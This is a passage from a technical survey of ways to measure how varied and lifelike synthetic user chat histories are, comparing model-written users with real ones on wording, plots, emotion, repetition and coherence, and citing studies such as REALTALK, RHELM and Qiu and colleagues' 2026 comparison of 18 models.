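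The clearest evidence that newer models use a narrower range of grammar comes from Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*. They gave models a *New York Times* headline and the first three words, and had them write the first paragraph of the news story. They then used a hand-built grammar of English to compare the constructions in the models' and journalists' sentences. The grammar could parse 93% to 95% of the journalists' sentences and 96% to 99% of the models'. The journalists used a wider mix of constructions than any model, and the newer, instruction-tuned models used a narrower mix than the older base models. The older models did use a wider mix of vocabulary types (finer versions of parts of speech) than the journalists, but the newer models did not.

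The newer models also wrote far fewer short sentences. Only 1% to 4% of their sentences had 15 or fewer tokens, compared with 35% to 39% for the older models and about 32% for the journalists in the 2025 sample. It is hard to say how much of this comes from tuning, because the newer models also differ in other ways and received a more explicit prompt that asked for a paragraph of two or three sentences. The share of short sentences is still a useful check on simulated users, since it takes very little computation and a user who almost never writes a short sentence is unconvincing.

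The average style of texts can change without the texts becoming more alike. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found a shift in average style, with 50% fewer pronouns and 33% more adjectives in essays that people wrote with a model than in essays they wrote alone. Both style shifts and homogeneity matter for a synthetic history, since a user who rarely says "I" may read more like a report than a person. To measure style shifts, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) divides the gap between a model's passage and a human one by the typical variation between two consecutive passages of human text, so a gap looks large only if it exceeds that variation.

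### Openings, closings and the effective number

Stock openings and closings are the easiest patterns for a reader to notice. Qiu and colleagues had a language model label whether each response had an opener before any substance, such as "That's a great question", and whether it had a formulaic sign-off, such as "I hope this helps". These yes-or-no labels are simple to compare and hardly depend on response length. But if all 180 conversations open with a formula, the labels can't distinguish one repeated formula from twenty different ones.

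It is better to sort the openings into types and see how evenly the history uses them. Simply counting the types would be misleading, because a type that appears once would count as much as one that appears 70 times. The Shannon index, which Gude and colleagues used for grammatical constructions, takes the shares into account:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of type i. The effective number of equally common types is e raised to the power H.

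Suppose a researcher sorts 100 session openings and finds that 70 begin with a greeting and a request, 20 with news about yesterday's problem and 10 with a complaint. Then:

H = 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.80

effective number = e^0.80 ≈ 2.2

The history has three types of opening, but because they are not equally common, it has only about as much variety as 2.2 equally common types would. On this measure, ten equally common types would score exactly 10.

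Gude and colleagues also used the Simpson index, 1 − Σ pᵢ², which is the chance that two random draws are of different types. Rare types affect it less than they affect the Shannon index. Its effective number, 1 ÷ Σ pᵢ², is 1.85 for the same openings, so a report should state whether it uses the Shannon or Simpson version. The Shannon version is the better default for a history whose rare events matter.

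The effective number of types depends on how finely the researcher divides them. "Asks for help" might be one type or fifteen, so the same labeller needs to apply the same set of labels to the human comparison text. The result also depends on the number of sessions, because a small sample will miss rare types, and twenty sessions can't have an effective number above 20. The effective number doesn't measure order, so seventy greetings in a row would score the same as seventy spread over six months.

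### Similar meanings

Mean pairwise similarity, the average cosine between embeddings, is the most common measure of shared meaning. It can detect a paraphrase that shares few words with the original, but it mostly reflects topic and reduces each text to one point. Qiu and colleagues compare two chatbot answers explaining what a linear graph is. One, several times as long as the other and full of headings, correctly says that each endpoint has one connection. The other says that every point has two, which its own example contradicts. The embedding similarity is 0.852, above the disputed threshold of 0.8, yet three human raters scored the pair's similarity at an average of 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

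Length can distort this measure. An embedding model accepts a limited number of tokens, and software may discard the rest of a long transcript without warning, so that the score is based only on the beginnings of the sessions.

Sentence-level matching compares smaller pieces. Qiu and colleagues embed each sentence separately. For every sentence in text A, they find the most similar sentence in text B and average these best matches to get P. They do the same from B to A to get R, and combine the two:

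match = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

If a short answer repeats three sentences from a long one, P is high but R is low, and the combined score stays moderate. The measure ignores sentence order, so two sessions with the same events in a different sequence score as nearly identical. Longer texts also tend to score higher, because each sentence has more possible matches.

To see which measure agrees better with readers, Qiu and colleagues had eight people rate 90 pairs of chatbot answers, with three ratings for each pair. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning, and sentence-level matching had a correlation of 0.606. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure ranked the pairs exactly as the raters did.) Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.140 with the ratings of form, which is not statistically significant. Whether both answers used bulleted lists had a correlation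 of 0.590 with the ratings of form.

When the raters judged overall similarity, meaning counted most, but form still made a difference between pairs that were equally close in meaning. The two correlations are based on only 90 pairs, so the advantage of sentence matching is less certain than it appears. Qiu and colleagues also removed formatting and tables before matching sentences but embedded the whole responses as written, so some of the improvement may come from the cleaner text.

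Embedding similarity may also miss stylistic changes a model makes when it edits human writing. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that language models make writing styles more alike while leaving the overall meaning unchanged, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports the same pattern when models polish or rephrase people's texts. So if a researcher has a model tidy up real chat logs, the logs may lose much of their stylistic variety while their average embedding similarity barely changes.

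The Vendi score turns pairwise similarities into an effective number. The researcher puts the similarities of n texts into a table with n rows and n columns, with 1 for each text's similarity to itself, and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues of this table, λ₁ to λₙ, are numbers that add up to 1 and take the place of the shares in the Shannon index:

Vendi score = e^H, where H = −Σ λᵢ ln(λᵢ)

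The score is 1 if all the texts are identical and n if no two have anything in common. If similarity is 1 for openings of the same type and 0 otherwise, the 70, 20 and 10 openings again give 2.2. With embeddings, the researcher doesn't have to define any types.

The Vendi score can differ between collections that have the same mean similarity. Suppose that every pair among 180 conversations has a similarity of 0.8. The Vendi score is about 4.6. If instead 161 of the conversations are identical and the other 19 have nothing in common with them or with one another, the mean similarity is still 0.8, but the Vendi score is only 1.9. The collection with 19 unusual conversations has the lower score, so a higher Vendi score does not guarantee that a history contains the rare events that might change an agent's values. The score also misses any differences that its embedding does not capture, and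 it tends to rise with the number of texts.

### Repeated ideas and plots

Some repetition is obvious to a reader but hard to detect with any of these measures. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the beginning of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a lost man asks a policeman the way. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give up and turns away. GPT-4 wrote 100 endings. The policeman tells the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mention a bakery. Each ending is plausible and the wording varies. Massaro's comparison relies on the rough assumption that different word sequences are different claims, so many of these endings would count as separate ideas.

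Xu and colleagues built a score for such echoes. They divide a story into short segments, cut it off at various points, and have a model write 20 new continuations from each point. GPT-4 then judges whether each continuation contains an event like the one in a given segment of the original story. For segment i and cut-off point j, the echo rate pᵢⱼ is the share of continuations that do. The score, which they call Sui Generis, is high when echoes are rare:

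SGᵢ = −Σ λʲ log(pᵢⱼ) ÷ Σ λʲ, summed over all cut-off points j before segment i

With λ set to 0.9, echoes count more when the model had seen less of the story. On 100 human stories and plot summaries, human segments scored well above those that GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote from the same starting points. The two models also echoed each other. When GPT-4 supplied the alternatives for Llama 3's stories, the scores rose by only 0.6 to 1.6 points, while human stories scored more than 6 points above Llama 3's. Both models are now old, and the size of the gap may not hold for newer ones.

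The same researchers tested how well various measures agree with people about whether two plot segments match. Four people judged 20 pairs. The correlation with their judgements was 0.85 for GPT-4, 0.50 for embedding similarity, 0.23 for n-gram diversity and 0.07 for the compression ratio. Twenty pairs is a very small test, but the order makes sense, because a plot detail such as a turn at the second left can recur in different words.

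Computing the full score for an average story of 500 words took 910 model calls and cost about $7 in 2025, and a synthetic history may be a thousand times as long. A simpler version is usually enough. The researcher can have a model summarize each session in a sentence or two, then find the share of other sessions that contain the same event, such as a landlord giving in after a polite letter. This share is an echo rate, and calculating it requires no new continuations.

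Another option is to label each session's problem, turning point and outcome, and compute an effective number for each. In *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024) had a model choose the labels. The model read random samples from the collection and proposed the features on which the texts differed most. It then sorted ten texts at a time into groups, and a further step checked the groups and removed unreasonable ones. Their score is the number of groups divided by the number of texts per group, averaged over thousands of draws. It ranges from 0.1, when all ten texts fall into one group, to 10, when each text has its own group. A plot that occurs in 1% of sessions will rarely appear in a draw of ten, so for a history it is better to fix the labels first and then apply them to every session.

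Labelling can introduce errors. Long sessions contain more events, which gives them more chances to match another session, so one or two labels per session is a reasonable limit. A labelling model may also treat two events as the same because they sound alike, or as different because the names have changed. If the generator also labels the sessions, any blind spot it has will affect both generation and labelling. Correcting the labels by hand for a sample of sessions is slow but worthwhile.

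### What current models repeat

In November 2026, Qiu and colleagues applied 25 measures to 18 models. The measures covered meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. Each model answered 279 open-ended prompts at least 30 times. For each measure, the researchers computed the average distance between two answers from the same model (D_intra), between answers from different models (D_inter) and between randomly chosen answers, mostly to different prompts (D_random). They then placed the second distance on a scale between the other two:

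N = (D_random − D_inter) ÷ (D_random − D_intra)

An N of 1 means that answers from two models differ no more than answers from one model do, and an N of 0 means that they differ as much as random answers do. D_inter and D_intra both compare answers to the same prompt, so the shared topic affects both, which answers part of Schaeffer and colleagues' objection.

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random answers | N |
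|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-level matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Overlap in wording (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Stock opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Stock closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

The first three columns of numbers are distances, so lower values mean more similar answers. BLEU, originally a score for machine translation, measures how many runs of up to four words two texts share.

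Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words". The table suggests that the same is true of one model's repeated answers. Their embeddings are very close, at a distance of 0.101, but their wording, at 0.837, is nearly as different as that of random answers. A synthetic history from one generator could therefore pass a test for repeated phrases and still repeat the same few ideas. One model's answers are quite consistent in whether they use stock openings and closings, while answers from different models differ in this almost as much as random answers do.

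The researchers also followed five families of open-weight models, with one release from each in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The distance between answers from the same model fell significantly on 17 of the 25 measures and rose significantly on 5, so newer models repeat themselves more. The distance between different models rose significantly on 14 measures and fell significantly on 7. The gap between models in the use of stock closings grew by 169%, and the gap in MTLD by 78%. Models became more alike in some respects, such as whether they use lists.

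Over the same period, the embedding distance between models fell by 10%, while the distance measured by sentence-level matching rose by 9.6%. A researcher using only embeddings would have concluded that models are converging, while one using only sentence matching would have concluded the opposite.

The 18 models behind these trends are mostly small or inexpensive, because each had to produce thousands of answers, and the largest commercial models may behave differently. Releases within a family sometimes differed in size or design, so the study can't show what caused the change. The prompts were also single questions. Over a long history, a model that can read its earlier sessions might repeat itself less than one that starts afresh each time, or it might copy its own patterns and repeat itself more.

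### Measures to report together

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* recommends reporting four measures alongside the text's length: the compression ratio, the same ratio for part-of-speech tags, self-repetition, and the average BLEU overlap between texts. These work for checking wording and grammar, but none would reliably find the second left. For a synthetic history, it would be more useful to drop some of the overlapping scores for wording and add measures of structure and events.

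| Measure | Text to score | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of messages and sentences | User and assistant separately | Messages of uniform size | All content |
| Self-repetition | Equal blocks from each session | Stock phrases | Paraphrases |
| Part-of-speech compression ratio | The same blocks | Repeated grammar | Vocabulary and meaning |
| Effective number of openings and closings | First and last messages | Stock beginnings and endings | Everything in between |
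| Sentence-level matching | Pairs of sessions on the same task | The same information in new words | The order of events |
| Effective number of plots | One or two labels per session | Repeated problems and outcomes | Detail below the level of the labels |

Reporting mean pairwise similarity as well lets others compare the result with published figures. None of the six measures captures mood, which needs separate scores, such as the entropy of sentiment labels.

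Averaging the measures into a single score would hide the most important differences. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, had GPT-5-mini revise 1,375 student essays under three different instructions and measured six structural features. Variation in cohesion, or how the parts of an essay connect, fell by 70% to 78%, while the number of perspectives in an essay became more varied. An average of the two could have suggested a moderate change in structure, even though they changed in opposite directions.

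A good score on wording can also mislead. With the word limit in place, the answers that Kambhatla and colleagues collected from DeepSeek-V3 had a lower compression ratio than the human answers (2.29 against 2.51) and less self-repetition (0.11 against 0.55). By those measures, the model's answers were more varied than the human ones. But the model had answered 100 different prompts once each, so neither figure shows how much its answers would vary if it answered one prompt 100 times, which is closer to how a generator might write a history.

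The researcher should choose the measures before generating the text, because with 25 available, almost any generated history will do well on some of them. The researcher should also report each result beside the comparison text's result on the same measure. If self-repetition is at the human level but the effective number of outcomes is 2, against 9 in a real user's log, the generator has varied its phrasing but not its outcomes. A new list of banned phrases will not fix this. The prompts need to specify different outcomes, including some in which the landlord refuses.

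## Checking emotional range, everyday repetition and coherence

Almost none of the scores described so far would change if a researcher shuffled the 180 conversations of a synthetic history. A reader would quickly notice, because a person's messages depend on what came before. For example, someone who asks on Tuesday how to get a landlord to fix a leak may ask again the following Monday, more curtly, because nobody came. A generated history can have varied wording and plots without any connections of this kind. To check for them, the researcher has to read the history in order and track how the user's mood changes, which problems recur, and how many of those the user resolves.

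### Ten real conversations beside a synthetic set

Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison so far in *REALTALK*. They recruited ten Americans aged 18 to 25 and had each chat with two partners for 16 to 21 days, producing ten conversations of about 17,000 tokens each. They compared these with LoCoMo, a 2024 set of model-written dialogues that researchers often use to test long-term memory. LoCoMo conversations average about 13,000 tokens, with two invented people exchanging small talk and the occasional picture over about 27 sessions.

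GPT-4o-mini scored each message for empathy on a scale from 0 to 6. Smaller classifiers trained on tweets gave each message a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative), one of 11 emotions and an intimacy score. Lee and colleagues computed averages for each speaker. The real people expressed a wider range of emotions than LoCoMo's synthetic speakers and differed more from one another. In the eight conversations with published figures, one speaker's average empathy was 0.87 and another's was 3.53. The synthetic speakers were more empathetic, even about bad news, and their messages were intimate from the start. The paper shows LoCoMo's scores only in charts, so the size of these differences is less clear than their direction.

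In Lee and colleagues' own figures for the same eight conversations, intimacy trended downward for 10 of the 16 speakers, which gives little support to their claim that real conversations gradually build intimacy. A synthetic user can therefore be realistic without growing steadily warmer. It matters more that the user doesn't treat the assistant as an old friend on the first day.

The real conversations were also untidy. People made typos and wrote "imo" and "dunno". The median reply took 2.22 minutes, but the mean was 20.98 minutes and the longest gap was 27.9 hours. Speakers sent an average of 2.31 messages in a row before the other person replied, and the longest run was 68. The paper says that pairs revisited topics 6 to 8 times, but its table labels these numbers "Topics", so they may be counts of topics rather than returns, and are not a safe target for how often a subject should come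 back.

The study has clear limits. Ten young people, mostly students, can't represent users in general. Their chat was casual and partly staged, since they had to send at least 50 messages a day, received a list of things to talk about, and were free to make things up. LoCoMo's generator is also old. And people talk to a new acquaintance differently from how they talk to a chatbot, which matters a great deal for emotion.

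### Sentiment entropy and emotional stability

Two of the study's measures are easy to apply to a synthetic history. Sentiment entropy is the Shannon index from the previous section, applied to the shares of positive, neutral and negative messages and measured in bits (base-2 logarithms). A user whose messages are 60% positive, 25% neutral and 15% negative has an entropy of 1.35 bits, and one with a mix of 90%, 7% and 3% has 0.56 bits. The maximum for three labels is 1.58 bits, when all three are equally common. The effective number of moods is 2 raised to the power of the entropy, or about 2.6 for the first user and 1.5 for the second.

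The real speakers in *REALTALK* ranged from 0.52 to 1.56 bits, so a synthetic user who scores 0.56 is as even in tone as some real people and isn't necessarily artificially cheerful. But if twenty synthetic users all scored between 0.5 and 0.6, that would be suspicious, because the real speakers varied much more. The researcher should therefore report the spread across users as well as the average.

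Like the effective number of openings, entropy ignores order. Emotional stability, the second measure, does depend on it. It is the share of a speaker's messages that have the same emotion label as that speaker's previous message:

stability = messages with the same label as the one before ÷ (all messages − 1)

The same formula works with sentiment labels, but a raw stability score can mislead because it depends heavily on the mix of labels. If the labels came in random order, the expected stability would be about Σ pᵢ², which is 0.45 for the 60/25/15 mix and 0.82 for the 90/7/3 mix. The real speaker with the lowest entropy, 0.52 bits, had a sentiment stability of 0.82. A random ordering of a similar mix would produce about the same figure, so this score alone is not evidence of a steady temperament.

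Subtracting the chance value is more useful. The researcher can find this value by shuffling the labels and recomputing the score many times. If the difference is well above zero, moods last. The same calculation works with one label per day, which suits a six-month history better. A generator that writes every session separately cannot carry a bad mood from Monday to Tuesday, so its day-to-day stability should be close to chance unless the prompts specify a bad week.

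Both measures depend on the classifier. One trained on tweets may label "great, another letter from my landlord" as positive, and it will label most plain requests as neutral. The researcher should run the same classifier on real messages of the same kind before drawing any conclusion from the synthetic ones.

### Simulated users beside real chatbot users

Chatbot logs provide a closer comparison than chats between acquaintances. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) extracted each user's task from 1,000 real chatbot conversations, in areas from nutrition to job applications. Seven simulated users then attempted the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. Six were general models prompted to act as a user, and the seventh, UserLM, was trained on real user messages.

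The simulated users were more emotionally expressive than the real ones, the reverse of the gap in *REALTALK*, and they often expressed joy. They also gave much more positive feedback. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports a similar gap for a standard simulator, with an emotional expression rate of 0.100 compared with 0.008 for real people. So a researcher who tells the generator to add emotion because of *REALTALK* may make an assistant's history less realistic. Real users of an assistant seem to show little emotion most of the time, and some of what they do show is irritation.

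Several studies have measured the difference in manner:

| Feature of the user's messages | Real users | Prompted simulators | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per conversation | 150 | 309–2,102 | Liu and colleagues |
| Words per turn | 9.2 | 54.6 | *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* |
| Short turns | 29.0% | 1.0% | *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) |
| Polite turns | 15.3% | 49.0% | *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* |
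| Turns with words such as "please" | 19.9% | 39.2% | *Lost in Simulation* (2026) |

The size of each gap depends on the model and the prompt. In *Lost in Simulation*, the simulated users wrote turns about as long as people's but were twice as likely to be polite. Newer models have narrowed some gaps. Liu and colleagues measured the distance between real and simulated label distributions, which is roughly the percentage of labels that would have to change for the two to match. For emotion, the distance was about 19 for GPT-4o-mini and only 2 to 5 for GPT-5.2. For feedback to the assistant, it was still about 27 for GPT-5.2, so a history could pass a test of sentiment entropy even if its user is much too easily satisfied.

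Typos show a similar pattern. *TRACER* (2026), a study of customer-service dialogues, found that slips, fillers and unfinished sentences were common among real customers and often absent from simulated ones. In the data from Liu and colleagues, a grammar checker measured an error rate of 9.17 for real users and about 2 to 3 for GPT-4o-mini, but one version of GPT-5.2 reached 9.91, so clean spelling is no longer a reliable sign of a synthetic user.

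UserLM was closest to the real users on most measures, with a distance of 3.0 on emotion and 6.7 on feedback. Part of its training data came from the same public collection as some of the test conversations, so the comparison favours it. Its messages were too short, at 90 words per conversation, and its vocabulary was much narrower than real users'.

Simulated users who don't complain can change what a researcher measures. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, AI agents completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, who supplied all the details at once and stayed cooperative when the agent made mistakes. The study measured task success, not values. But researchers studying values might want to know whether an assistant becomes more defensive or more submissive with unreasonable users, and they can't observe this if the simulated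 users are always reasonable.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, found the same positivity in models simulating users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video and shopping app. Real customers often expressed strong negative feelings to customer service, while the models playing them stayed neutral or positive. The researchers also compared how much each user's behaviour varied over time with how much users differed from one another. The ratio of the first to the second was about 0.29 for real people and 0.7 to 0.87 for simulated people, so a simulated user differed from their own past behaviour nearly as much as from another user. This supports the finding in *REALTALK* that synthetic people are too alike, with 200 real users instead of ten, although the behaviour was mostly actions such as liking and sharing.

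### Why repetitive text can lack ordinary repetition

Synthetic histories can seem both too repetitive and not repetitive enough. They reuse stock phrases and the same kinds of plot, but seldom return to a particular errand, question or complaint.

Suppose that 36 of the 180 conversations are about a landlord. In one history, each introduces a new problem (a leak, a deposit, a noisy boiler) and ends with a polite letter that works. In another, 20 of them are about the same leak. The user asks for a letter, then a firmer one, forgets what the first one said and asks for it again, complains that the assistant's advice was useless, and then asks how to mop up water. The second history may score as more repetitive on measures of plot and wording, although it is more lifelike.

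A generator that starts over from the same prompt each time tends to write the first kind of history, because nothing links one leak to the next. A summary of earlier sessions can provide that link, but if the prompt also requires something new each day, the generator will treat the leak as finished.

Filtering removes ordinary repetition too. The recommended settings for UserLM include a filter that rejects any message identical to one the simulated user has already sent in the conversation. This keeps the model from getting stuck in a loop, but it also prevents the simulated user from typing "try again" twice. *PlatoLM* (2023) describes a collection of real conversations in which 8.43% of sessions contained a question that the user repeated in a later turn, often because the assistant had not answered it properly. Deleting these repeats as duplicates can remove evidence that the assistant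 failed to answer.

Real people often repeat themselves over longer periods. For *MeanCache*, Gill, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) asked 20 regular ChatGPT users to run a script on their own computers. The users had written 27,000 queries over an average of 332 days, and on average 31% of a person's queries closely resembled one they had written earlier. The sample was small and came largely from universities. Participants shared only totals, so nobody else can tell whether they were returning to an unsolved problem or asking for the same sort of help with a new paragraph.

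People repeat mistakes as well. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined logs from a chatbot that could not open web pages. Of 144 users who wrongly assumed it could, 26 made the same assumption in more than one conversation, and these 26 accounted for nearly half of all conversations with that assumption. No user repeatedly asked for images, perhaps because that failure was obvious at once, although some users may have stopped using the chatbot. The figures are lower bounds because they include only the conversations that an automatic filter found.

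Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 users through 140,000 sessions and found that they quickly settled into stable ways of asking and kept reusing their phrasing. This is a reason not to scatter typos at random through a synthetic history, since a real person who writes "definately" in March will probably still write it in August.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, reached a similar conclusion from six months of data on about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Individual users changed very little. On average, their messages became 6% to 10% more complex, and the number of different kinds of task they attempted fell by roughly 10% to 30%, though some users may have changed a lot in opposite directions. A synthetic user who starts with recipes and moves on to financial modelling by the sixth month would therefore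 be atypical of Copilot users.

Nobody appears to have measured everyday repetition in a synthetic history and compared it with a real log of the same length. The nearest evidence is indirect, and it doesn't all point the same way. Within a single conversation, *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that prompted simulators restate their requirements far more than real users do. Across days, Chen and colleagues compared the Kuaishou users with LoCoMo. They listed the categories of interest that came up each day and computed the share that did not carry over:

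daily drift = 1 − (categories present on both days ÷ categories present on either day)

The average was 0.63 for the real users and 0.17 for the synthetic ones, so a synthetic person's interests changed little from one day to the next. This is a loose comparison, because scrolling through videos exposes a person to many more subjects than a chat with a friend does. The measure also uses broad categories, so a synthetic user could score low by talking about cooking every day without ever asking the same question twice.

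### Measuring returns and loose ends

Where no established test exists, a researcher can build one from a few simple counts. The researcher also needs to calculate each count on a real log for comparison.

The first count is of near-duplicate requests:

repeat rate = requests that closely resemble an earlier one ÷ all requests after the first

*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) removes common words from each prompt and counts the prompt as a repeat if its similarity to any earlier prompt in the conversation is at least 0.72. In a request history, the comparison has to include earlier sessions too. The threshold won't transfer to another similarity measure, so it is best set by hand on about 100 pairs of real requests. The repeat rate also rises with the length of the log, because the 500th request has 499 earlier ones to match. Gill and colleagues' participants wrote about 1,350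 queries each, so a repeat rate of 31% is too high a target for a history of 300.

The researcher should then read a sample of the matches to see whether the user is returning to the same matter, such as by asking again to shorten a cover letter for the same job. A match that involves a second landlord with a second leak is a repeated plot and belongs with the measures in the previous section.

The return time of a topic is the number of days between one appearance and the next. Suppose the leak comes up on days 3, 4, 5, 40 and 41, as a problem that flares up might. The gaps are 1, 1, 35 and 1 days, with a mean of 9.5 and a median of 1. If a generator instead mentions the leak on days 3, 12, 22, 31 and 41, as if on a schedule, the mean and median are both 9.5.

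Dividing the mean gap by the median gap therefore gives a quick test of unevenness, both for topics and for message times. The result is 1 for evenly spaced events and about 1.4 for events that occur at random at a constant rate. For the replies in *REALTALK*, it is 9.5. A history with one session at nine o'clock every morning fails this test whatever the sessions contain. Random time stamps are only slightly better, since real activity comes in bursts with long silences between them.

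To count abandoned threads, the researcher lists every problem or plan that the user raises and labels how it ends. The user may report a solution, say that they have given up, or never mention it again. The share in the last group is the abandonment rate. Threads that begin in the final month should not count, because the history may end before they do. Many real threads will also stop for ordinary reasons, since a person who fixes a tap, for example, has little reason to tell the chatbot.

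Contradictions that reflect real changes, as when a user moves house and gives a new address, need to be counted separately from slips, such as a sister who is 29 in one session and 31 a month later. Generators make slips, and too many will confuse the subject agent. But people also misremember, exaggerate and change their minds without announcing it, so a six-month history with no unexplained contradictions is unrealistically consistent. None of the studies here reports how often people make slips, so the researcher would first have to count them in real logs.

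Suitable logs are scarce. WildChat, the largest public collection, has more than 2.6 million users, but according to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), nearly 95% of them had only one conversation. Only 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Hicke and Tomlinson warn that WildChat's users are unusually heavy and skilled, and that many of its conversations are automated requests built from templates. These requests would greatly inflate the repeat rate, so the researcher needs to remove them before counting. WildChat also identifies people only by IP address, so it may count several people as one or one person as two. A dozen volunteers who run the counts on their own chat histories, as Gill and colleagues' participants did, may be a better reference than hundreds of WildChat users.

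### Histories in which everything matters

A synthetic history can also be too coherent. In many of them, a user mentions a sore knee because the knee will matter later, and every problem reaches a conclusion. This usually happens because the builders plan the events first and then write conversations to convey them, so every conversation is tied to an event.

Newer memory benchmarks, such as *RHELM*, try to make their histories more realistic. In *Beyond Static Dialogues*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built *RHELM* by having a model plan events for each of ten invented people over a simulated year. For each event, a random draw decides whether it goes well or badly, and the model writes up the outcome and updates the person's profile. Another step periodically removes outdated details. The model then splits each day's outcome into separate points, and each point becomes the topic of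 a conversation. Each person also has emails, journals and reports that match the events.

The random draw is an improvement because it guarantees some failures. But Zhang and colleagues describe bad outcomes as "critical milestones" that alter the rest of the story. In their example, an injury on a bicycle trip changes the activities that follow. Most bad outcomes in life are much smaller. A missed bus or a burnt dinner spoils an evening and has no further effect. A history in which each failure redirects the plot may therefore be less lifelike than one with fewer failures. Another limitation, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, is that most of the invented people are highly educated professionals.

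*DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) gives a rough idea of how eventful such histories are. It used plans that set when each kind of memory change should occur, then labelled the finished conversations. Of 50,961 sessions, 20,590 (about 40%) required the agent to revise or delete something it had already stored, or to add an entry as part of such an update. That share is sensible for a test of memory, but it would be surprising if a real person's sessions with a chatbot required such changes as often. There is no comparable count for real logs.

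*DolphinBench* addresses the problem more directly by including everyday exchanges in its weekly plans alongside the main events. Its users still write long messages, averaging about 100 to 150 tokens when calculated from the published totals, while the real users in Liu and colleagues' data wrote about 21 words per turn. Some of the difference may come from the setting, since *DolphinBench* portrays people at work.

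Uneventful sessions added from another source can differ in style from the rest of the history. Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong (2025), in *ConvoMem Benchmark*, criticize LongMemEval, an earlier benchmark, for borrowing its filler conversations from other datasets, because a system could then find the conversations that contain the facts by style alone. They generate both kinds in the same way, which removes this clue but also gives uneventful days the same style as eventful ones. For a value study, a consistent style is probably the lesser fault, because a noticeable change in style would draw the subject agent's attention to the events under test and might help it recognize the history as artificial.

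The descriptions of these four benchmarks concentrate on whether the histories are consistent and whether the questions have correct answers. This is a reasonable concern, since *DolphinBench* cites an audit that found wrong answers to 99 of 1,540 questions in LoCoMo. But none of the four compares its histories with real users' records to show that they are realistic, and *DolphinBench* acknowledges that its histories may lack the variety of real conversations. Without such a comparison, Zhang and colleagues' claim that their random draw effectively simulates the ups and downs of life is an impression.

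Real users' actions can depend on what they did or saw days earlier, so making every session independent would not be the right remedy. Chen and colleagues took 180 important actions on Kuaishou, such as purchases, and traced each one back through the user's records. More than 60% depended on something from over three days earlier. One purchase of a phone brand's product followed 12 days of searches, videos and a live stream. A language model found these chains and people checked them, but the sample included only chains that ended in an action. Users responded positively to fewer than 10% of the items they saw, a rate that the models simulating them greatly overestimated.

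A deletion test can show whether a synthetic history has this balance. The researcher removes one session and asks a model or a human reader whether any later session refers to it or no longer makes sense. Repeating this for a random sample of sessions gives the share that matter to the rest of the history. If almost all of them do, the history is too tightly planned, and the generator needs to add days on which the user asks for a synonym, gets one and leaves. If none do, the history is a set of unrelated conversations, and later sessions need to mention the leak again.

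## Choosing the model or models that write the text

A researcher who wants 180 conversations with an ordinary, slightly impatient user has four options for generating them. Most researchers prompt an assistant model, such as a commercial chatbot, to play the user. They could instead use a base model, fine-tune a model on real people's messages, or divide the writing among several models. These options differ in how much of the variety in human text they keep, so it helps to know at what stage of training that variety disappears.

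### Base models and assistant models

*BARE* (Zhu, Asawa et al., 2025) compared the base and assistant versions of Llama-3.1-70B. Each saw three examples and wrote hundreds of new items. The base model's emails had an average embedding similarity of 0.350, against 0.450 for the assistant's, and the gap was about the same for school maths problems. When the models could choose which of 20 online newsgroups to write posts for, the base model covered 19 groups in 500 posts and the assistant covered 14. The base model was more varied even though the researchers sampled its tokens more conservatively.

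Coding problems were the exception, with the base model the less varied of the two (0.468 against 0.389) because it kept copying phrases from the examples in its prompt. A base model shown three sample conversations about a landlord may likewise produce many near-copies of them.

The assistant's items usually looked more realistic when judged one at a time. GPT-4o had more trouble telling them from real ones, but Zhu and colleagues point out that a model can pass this test by always writing the most typical item. Judging conversations one at a time therefore favours a generator whose conversations resemble one another.

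Stronger assistant models do not necessarily produce more varied output. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) found that assistant models favoured 7 when asked for a random number and became almost fully predictable in some states of simple games. Models with better scores on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

### Where training removes variety

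Post-training has up to three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers. Preference training then uses pairs of answers to make the better one in each pair more likely. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that meet some standard, such as getting a sum right.

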